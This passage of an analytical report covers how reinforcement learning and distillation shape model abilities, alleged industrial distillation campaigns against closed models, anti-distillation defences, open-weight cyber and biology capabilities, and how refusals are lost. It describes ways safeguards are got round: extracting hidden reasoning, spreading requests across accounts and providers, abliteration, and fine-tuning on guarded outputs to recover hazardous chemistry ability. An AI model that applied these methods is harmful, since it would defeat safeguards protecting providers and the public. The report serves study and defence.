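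*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that power sampling did not do so consistently. Its main comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pass@1 on four years of AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with GRPO. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Training had therefore changed a small number of token choices, and exaggerating the original model's probabilities did not reliably produce them. The original model might still make the same choices occasionally.

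### Why reliability can amount to new ability

No finite test can prove that a model is incapable of producing a solution, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. It is more useful to ask whether the model can succeed within the number of attempts someone could realistically make. For tasks with many steps, this makes sharpening hard to distinguish from new ability.

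Consider a task with ten steps, all of which must be right, and assume that errors at each step are independent:

| Chance of getting each step right | At least one success in 64 attempts at a single step | All ten steps right in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

A model in the top row can do every step, but no practical number of attempts would complete the task. Training that moves it to the third row only makes each step more reliable, but the model can then complete the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way. Agents depend on this reliability because repeating a step helps only if the agent can tell that the step went wrong and can undo it, which may be impossible after it deletes the wrong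 file.

Reinforcement learning on a whole task can't improve a model that never completes it, because there is no success to reward. Qu (2026) confirmed this in *Primitives and Paths*, using made-up tasks and three small models. Some versions of the models could reliably carry out every part of a task, but they failed to improve because they never combined the parts correctly during training. Reinforcement learning produced large gains after the models were first trained on a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the parts.

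Qu uses this to explain why studies disagree. If a model sometimes produces whole solutions, training mostly makes them more frequent. If it has only the parts, training can teach it to combine them, as long as it finds at least a few successes or gets some help. If it lacks some of the parts, it needs new examples or a teacher first. A study's answer therefore depends largely on its starting model and tasks.

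### Whether distillation is different

A teacher model can supply reasoning that the student would never have written. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Unlike the versions trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model stayed clearly ahead of the original no matter how many attempts both were given. This is the strongest evidence that distillation can widen the range of problems a model solves, although it comes from only one distilled model.

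On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning in this respect, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. The student may also need reliability more than new solutions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter student succeeded sometimes, but less often than its teacher, on 54% of the training problems. That is more than twice the share that only the teacher could solve. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figure was 36%, about five times the share that only the teacher could solve.

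Some stronger teachers add nothing. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model may score higher only by fitting the same training data more closely.

Imitation can even reduce the number of questions a model solves. After Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their search model on 200 expert examples of how to find the answers, it solved 73 of the 100 two-stage questions, four fewer than before. Their model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only one that the imitating model solved. The examples came from the dataset's own annotations, not a stronger model, so this result does not apply directly to distillation from a good teacher.

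### Leaked questions and meaningless rewards

A model's score may rise without the model gaining a new ability or using an old one better. If test questions leaked into the pre-training data, as those of SWE-bench Verified did, a model may have partly memorised the answers, and further training could make it recall them more reliably.

Recent questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. Yang tested models on 276 contest problems, some of them newer than any of the models. Reinforcement learning raised reliability on these problems by an average of 8.1 points among the models whose starting versions finished at least 90% of their answers. Leaks therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gain, though only some of the problems were new enough to rule out leaks.

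Yang cites 2025 experiments by Shao and others in which rewards unrelated to correctness also reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning in some models. A random reward can't teach mathematics, because it favours right and wrong answers equally often. But training on it can strengthen habits the model already has, some of which may raise its score.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training runs mainly changed how the model set out its answers, while longer runs also modestly improved its reasoning. Researchers can therefore check a gain by repeating the training with random rewards. If the model improves just as much, its score is little evidence of what correct rewards taught it.

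Training on one subject can help with a related one. All 20 of Yang's models trained on competition mathematics, and most had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning data. Reliability on physics rose in all 16 models whose starting versions usually finished within the token limit, by an average of 3.2 points. Training does not always help with other subjects. Zhai and colleagues' model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training on search questions.

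### Results on unseen and long tasks

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and they can train for the benchmarks they know. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Nathan Lambert, Interconnects, 2026) argues that open-weight developers are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, and that the Chinese ones focus slightly more on scores than closed American developers do.

In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested whether DeepSeek V4's gains held outside the benchmarks. It chose its tests before seeing any results. According to NIST, V4 looked competitive with leading American models in DeepSeek's own report but did worse on several tests missing from that report. These included PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles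 that is only partly public.

Secondary accounts give an idea of the size of the drop. According to Live in the Future, V4 scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81% for an American model. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% on a set of 285 hacking challenges and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, based on part of the set. Critics quoted by Doolpa object that private tests put open-weight models at a disadvantage because their developers can't prepare for the tests. But that also makes such tests useful for checking whether an ability extends beyond familiar questions.

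Kimi K3 shows a similar contrast. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after K3's launch, the British and American governments released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). This gap may reflect weakness in cyberattacks more than weakness on unfamiliar questions, because a model can be strong at general coding and still have had little training in writing exploits.

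Long tasks can widen the difference too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. In results quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), open-weight models were further behind closed ones on a long cyber range than on narrow hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. Small differences in reliability at each step could produce this result, though the tests do not show the cause.

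However, open-weight models do not always fall behind on new tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest. This shows that an open-weight model can match a strong closed one on long tasks that neither developer is likely to have trained for. But Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro from October, so K3.1 Pro may still trail the newest closed models.

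These comparisons test whole models, so they can't show whether the gains from a single training stage hold outside the benchmarks. The Surge AI run on Kimi K2.7 Code is more direct evidence, because its gains extended to coding tasks that take several hours. But its pass@1 scores don't show whether the original model could have solved the same tasks with hundreds of attempts.

### What evaluators can infer

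If an ability is latent, a developer can look for it before release by giving the model many attempts, enough tokens and a way to recognise success. If the model succeeds even occasionally, others may be able to make it succeed routinely.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. If it fails 64 out of 64 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails 1,024 out of 1,024, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which may be enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

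Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used very small models on text puzzles to estimate how often a rare but useful action must succeed during training for a model to learn it. They counted the groups of attempts in which the action could be expected to succeed at least once. One run in ten learned the action with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. At one level of rarity, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget.

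With a success rate of 0.3% and groups of eight, the even-odds figure of 35 implies about 1,500 groups, or 12,000 attempts. DeepSWE-Preview's training used roughly 100,000 attempts. The threshold may be very different for a large model, since it varied with training method and model size even in these experiments. But the calculation shows that a modest training run could bring out an ability that had not appeared in a thousand attempts.

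The number of attempts needed grows in proportion as success becomes rarer. At a success rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 35 million attempts, which only a few organisations could afford today. A good teacher or worked examples can make most of those attempts unnecessary by showing the model what to do. How capable others can make the model therefore depends on their budgets and on the teachers available to them.

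## How much can open-weight developers learn from closed models?

How far others can improve an open-weight model depends partly on which teacher models they have access to, and the strongest models are closed. Anyone with an account can still ask a closed model questions and train another model on the replies. Providers call this adversarial distillation when a developer does it without permission. American companies and officials accuse several Chinese developers of open-weight models of doing it on an industrial scale.

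### What a hosted model gives and withholds

Every customer of a closed model receives its final answers. A customer who uses it as an agent also receives its tool calls, which are the commands, searches and file edits for the customer's software to carry out. The provider can't hide these, because the software has to run them. They add up to a fairly complete record of how the model did a job. Together AI trained CoderForge-Preview on 155,000 such records, though those came from an open-weight model.

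A closed model's provider withholds the weights and usually the token probabilities, which rules out the standard form of on-policy distillation. It also withholds the exact reasoning trace. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only a summary of their reasoning.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a closed model can invent new training tasks, clean up existing data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as well as supply answers to imitate. Grading is most useful for work that no test suite can check properly. CNAS's example is converting a whole codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge the result. Like a test suite, a closed model used as a grader can also reward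 a solution that it would never have written.

### Exact traces against summaries

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists attempts to obtain reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from the exact traces and reported the result on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives the details. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on the summaries that customers see and another on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on SEC-bench Pro and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model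 can get in exploiting known flaws in browsers and similar software.

| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting with the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens per student. The student trained on exact traces scored higher every time, but reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the type of trace. It raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 12 points on ExploitBench and 29 on SEC-bench Pro, while the final gaps between the students were 10 and 8 points.

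The advantage reversed when the students had only about 16,000 tokens to reason with. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. A likely reason is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish.

The experiment used the same teacher throughout, so it measures what exact traces add beyond summaries, not how much a student gains from having a closed teacher at all. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that the reasoning it hides is worth hiding. It tested only one student model in one field, though it says it is continuing with other students and training methods.

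Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, partly reconstructed hidden reasoning and found that, after reinforcement learning, small student models gained about as much from the reconstruction as from full traces. Those models had at most 3 billion parameters and worked on mathematics, some of it at school level. In long security tasks, a summary probably leaves out more of what a student model needs.

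### The alleged campaigns

The most detailed public accusation came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through services that resell it.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic describes | Rough volume in tokens |
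|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning | account data that led to specific researchers | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use | account data that matched senior employees' public profiles | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use | account data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans | 120 to 325 billion |

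The last column is based on Nathan Lambert's estimate, quoted by CNAS, that all 16 million exchanges together contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The column assumes that exchanges were equally long in all three campaigns, which may be wrong.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and that it is highly confident in all three attributions. But outsiders can't check the evidence, because Anthropic's post describes it without including the account records.

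OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which Anthropic dated from 22 April to 5 June. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based laboratories in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd lists Xiaomi among them.

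OpenAI reported its own case on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign targeted the exact reasoning that OpenAI hides. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, which grew until about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded.

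OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity was related. Its post gives no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and the company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This attribution is therefore weaker than Anthropic's, since Anthropic at least described the kind of evidence it relied on.

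CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply. DeepSeek had rebutted similar allegations about its R1 model in 2025. The Chinese government responded to the 2026 accusations after the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the campaigns began by late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about them.

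China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique. The American agencies and companies agree that distillation is a legitimate method. Their complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of contract, which the ministry's description of distillation doesn't address.

### How much of open-weight progress this explains

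Anthropic claims that these Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. CNAS infers the same from the developers' behaviour, since companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to run such large operations without benefiting from them. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". These are good reasons to think that distillation helps, but they don't show how much.

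CNAS cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that R1's supervised fine-tuning used 6.4 billion tokens in total. It argues that the estimated number of tokens taken from Claude would exceed this by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies. But an equal split gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is roughly 8 to 21 times R1's total, or about one order of magnitude more.

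The actual division was far from equal. DeepSeek's exchanges come to less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's come to 19 to 51 times that amount. Claude's output could therefore explain a good deal of what MiniMax's models can do as coding agents. Distilling closed models could explain very little of DeepSeek's progress, unless DeepSeek also ran campaigns that Anthropic didn't detect or drew heavily on other companies' models. CNAS thinks the true volumes are probably much larger than those reported.

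The amount of data a developer collects from a closed model is only a loose guide to how much its own model improves, because a small amount of good data can have a large effect. DeepSeek's examples from R1 greatly improved a small Llama model at mathematics. But those examples included R1's full reasoning, and the Llama model started far behind R1. A model already close to the frontier has less to learn from the same number of answers.

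Data from a strong closed model can also fail to help, as Together AI found when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Claude's outputs before reinforcement learning.

Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that a closed teacher mainly provides a better starting point. In nearly all their small models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k (the share solved at least once in k attempts) more when k was high. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. A developer that has distilled a closed model still needs tasks, environments and chips for reinforcement learning.

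Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much distillation improves a large model. CNAS explains that this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS mentions limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved some public models on particular benchmarks.

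Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because coding skill is easier to distil or because the developers used their limited computing power on skills that sell. CNAS acknowledges that the available evidence can't separate these explanations.

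Lambert's essay *The distillation panic* shows how broad the term "distillation" is. In post-training, it covers routine uses such as generating answers, collecting preferences and checking results, as well as deliberate attempts to transfer a particular skill. A count of exchanges does not distinguish between these uses, so those who think the effect is overstated can reasonably object that 16 million exchanges may include a lot of ordinary data work, some of which another model could have done.

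The available evidence suggests that learning from closed models has probably shortened the lag of some open-weight developers, most plausibly in coding agents, but that these developers' own training explains much of their progress. The companies that claim a larger effect compete with the developers they accuse, and only those companies have the records that could confirm or refute their claims.

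If distillation is valuable, there is a case for letting American open-weight laboratories distil closed models. They could then compete with Chinese developers on more equal terms, and users who want open weights would have more American models to choose from. The counterargument is that closed developers pay for the original training and would have less reason to do so if rivals could freely copy the results. The distilled models could also lack the originals' safeguards.

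CNAS defines adversarial distillation as distillation done for a foreign adversary, so its definition wouldn't cover an American laboratory. OpenAI's rules apply to every customer, and since 20 November 2026 they have barred using its models or their output to create training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model. American developers can already get some of the benefit second-hand by learning from Chinese open-weight models, whose weights and reasoning traces are available to anyone.

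### Defences and their limits

Since extraction attempts have often targeted reasoning, both OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on protecting it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and separate filters check both the requests and the replies, including tool calls. In its own tests, AI attackers that adapted their approach tried to extract the reasoning. The first column of figures is for GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences, and the second is for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November:

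| Reasoning that the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are average success rates. The models and the defences both differ, so the new filters don't account for all of the improvement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. However, Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so its figures would also fall if some distillers had switched to a method it couldn't see.

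Defenses against distillation also burden ordinary customers. With OpenAI's newer models, software that edits earlier parts of a conversation can make the model lose its previous reasoning. The model then has to reason again, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic says its filters block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because these tokens are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

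Providers also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a data analysis from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even if each request looks harmless on its own. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But replacement accounts are easy to get. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

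A distiller can also spread its requests over several companies. Claude, for example, is available through Amazon's cloud service as well as from Anthropic, and Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts with model developers. As CNAS points out, each company then sees only some of the requests.

Another approach is to alter the output so that it is less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the probabilities from which software picks each token. Where several tokens would be acceptable, the software favours those likely to harm a student model trained on them. The reader should still get a good answer, but a model trained on many such traces should learn less.

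Javaheri and colleagues tested this on a student with half a billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. They used the method at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was clearly worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference, and the student ended up better than one that had received only reinforcement learning. The highest strength did lasting damage to the student, but only because it had ruined the teacher's answers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a commercial product.

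*The Distillation Game* (2026) points to another weakness. Tests of these defences usually assume that the student learns equally from everything it receives. On two sets of mathematics problems, students that gave more weight to the most useful examples recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability. The resource-intensive defences then had much less of an advantage over a simple one that needs few resources.

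Altered output may be more useful as evidence of distillation than as a way to prevent it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting traces either to spoil training or to add a hidden mark that the provider can later verify. If such marks survived further training, a provider could support an accusation without publishing its customers' data.

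### The American government's response

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy addressed the issue in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", according to ASIS International. He attributed the campaigns mainly to organisations based in China, and outlined plans to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign organisations accountable.

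A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would go further by directing the government to identify, punish and deter distillation by "entities of concern". The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill, which CNAS calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, the day before the memorandum. The bill was still a proposal in June. In November, OpenAI was still calling for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models. It also supported tighter controls on chip exports.

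To impose sanctions, a government would need better public evidence than the companies have provided so far, or would have to be willing to act on evidence it keeps secret. An accused developer could lose customers and suppliers abroad, but people who had already downloaded a model's weights would still have them.

### Why selling access also teaches open models

According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much a student model gains depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training. Export controls are meant to limit the computing power. Closed developers can only partly limit the outputs, because paying customers buy the same answers and tool calls that distillers want.

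Once a company has distilled a closed model's skills into an open-weight model, other developers can learn from the open-weight model without fraudulent accounts. They can also read its exact reasoning and compute its token probabilities, which the closed model's provider withheld for its own model.

A company that offers a closed model to the public therefore influences what open-weight models will learn. This matters most for abilities that the company considers dangerous. Anthropic says Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Refusals and filters can stop a closed model from helping with an attack, but its ordinary work on defensive security can still teach a student model skills useful for attacking. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting who may use the model or which tasks it will do, though this also limits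 some legitimate customers. It has to make that choice before the model goes on sale, because it can't recall answers that others have already collected.

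## Do dangerous abilities rise too, and can weights be made to resist this?

Distillation and reinforcement learning raise whatever abilities the training data and rewards favour, useful or dangerous. How far a dangerous ability rises depends largely on whether a computer can score attempts at it and how much of the skill people can write down. Breaking into software suits this kind of training almost as well as writing software does, but making a biological weapon suits it much less because so much of the difficulty is in the laboratory work.

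### Hacking is close to ordinary programming

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A computer can check whether an exploit works, much as it can check whether a bug fix works. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the testing software looks for 16 signs of progress, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Early signs include crashing the program, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Such a score gives partial credit, like the reward in the Surge AI run on Kimi K2.7 Code.

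Practice tasks are also plentiful. CAISI took 285 difficult hacking challenges from a single training platform. Whenever a project publicly fixes a security flaw, it leaves behind a vulnerable version and a corrected one, the same kind of pair that developers use to build coding environments. Hacking and programming also share many skills, since both involve reading unfamiliar code, running tools and finding out why a program misbehaves.

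OpenAI's November 2026 distillation experiment is direct evidence that such training raises offensive ability. Its tasks covered programming and defensive security, yet a light round of reinforcement learning nearly doubled the student models' scores on ExploitBench.

Moonshot saw a similar effect while making Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

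Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released, but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared that version with an unfiltered one on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) adds that the released version still did better than its predecessor.

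The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. General coding practice probably carries over to exploits, and Kimi K3 had probably learned a good deal about security before the extra training. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer that trains a strong model further on ordinary code should expect its hacking ability to rise, even without hacking tasks.

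### How far open-weight models have come in cyberattacks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

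Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly stronger. According to NIST, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was a meaningful improvement on one set of long challenges, where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but had no verified solutions in a harder set.

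The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller no examples to copy. But the British and American tests measured only how well K3 performed, so they don't show whether distillation is the cause.

Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed the security data from its extra training. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed roughly the same while open-weight models have become more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate from Epoch AI, based on GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that scores highest on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

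Closed models have also advanced. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. That range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, they would reach this level in the first half of 2027. But AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

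Most of these results probably understate what a determined user could do. In its July tests, AISI did not train the open-weight models further or make a special effort to bring out their best performance. Users can also make many attempts with a cheap model. At the developers' prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, ten runs would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, though, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

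### Biology depends more on practice

Biology offers far fewer automatic checks. Software can mark a multiple-choice question about viruses, but it usually can't check whether a written procedure would work in a laboratory. Someone has to carry the procedure out, which can take weeks, and a failure may be due to the instructions or to the person following them. Laboratory work therefore can't supply rewards nearly as fast as coding can. DeepSWE-Preview learned to fix bugs from roughly 100,000 attempts, each of which a computer could mark within minutes.

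Much laboratory skill is also tacit, which means people learn it by doing and rarely write all of it down. Examples include handling delicate equipment, keeping samples uncontaminated and noticing when something is going wrong. A model can learn to describe this work, but the user still has to do it.

Distillation requires no laboratory work, because a teacher model can supply its knowledge as text. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from guarded closed models could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry ability between it and an unrestricted frontier model.

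By August 2025, open-weight models did nearly as well as closed ones on written biology tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well.

An AI model that gives good answers may still not help a novice much in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether such help makes a difference. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked on their own at five tasks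 modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no procedures.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

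Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, though the difference just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group got through. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had anything from a modest negative effect to a large benefit.

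The trial tested closed models from mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Its results are old evidence about the models of December 2026, and they don't cover open-weight models with further training in biology. Newer models may also have fewer of the problems the trial revealed. For example, the tested models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got technical details wrong in another task.

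But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also need to watch someone do the work, and training a model to write better answers won't provide that. The evidence that further training raises dangerous ability is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks, where the model can carry out the attack itself, than for biology, where a person has to do the work using the model's answers.

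### Refusals are easy to lose

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training usually leaves the underlying ability in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can bring the hidden ability back.

Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, so this can happen without the person doing the fine-tuning intending it. One likely reason is that most training data shows a model answering every request. If a company trains a model on thousands of helpful replies and no refusals, the model becomes more likely to answer requests in general, including ones it would originally have refused.

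Many people remove models' refusals on purpose. One method, called abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the hosting site Hugging Face has thousands of versions of open-weight models that lack safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

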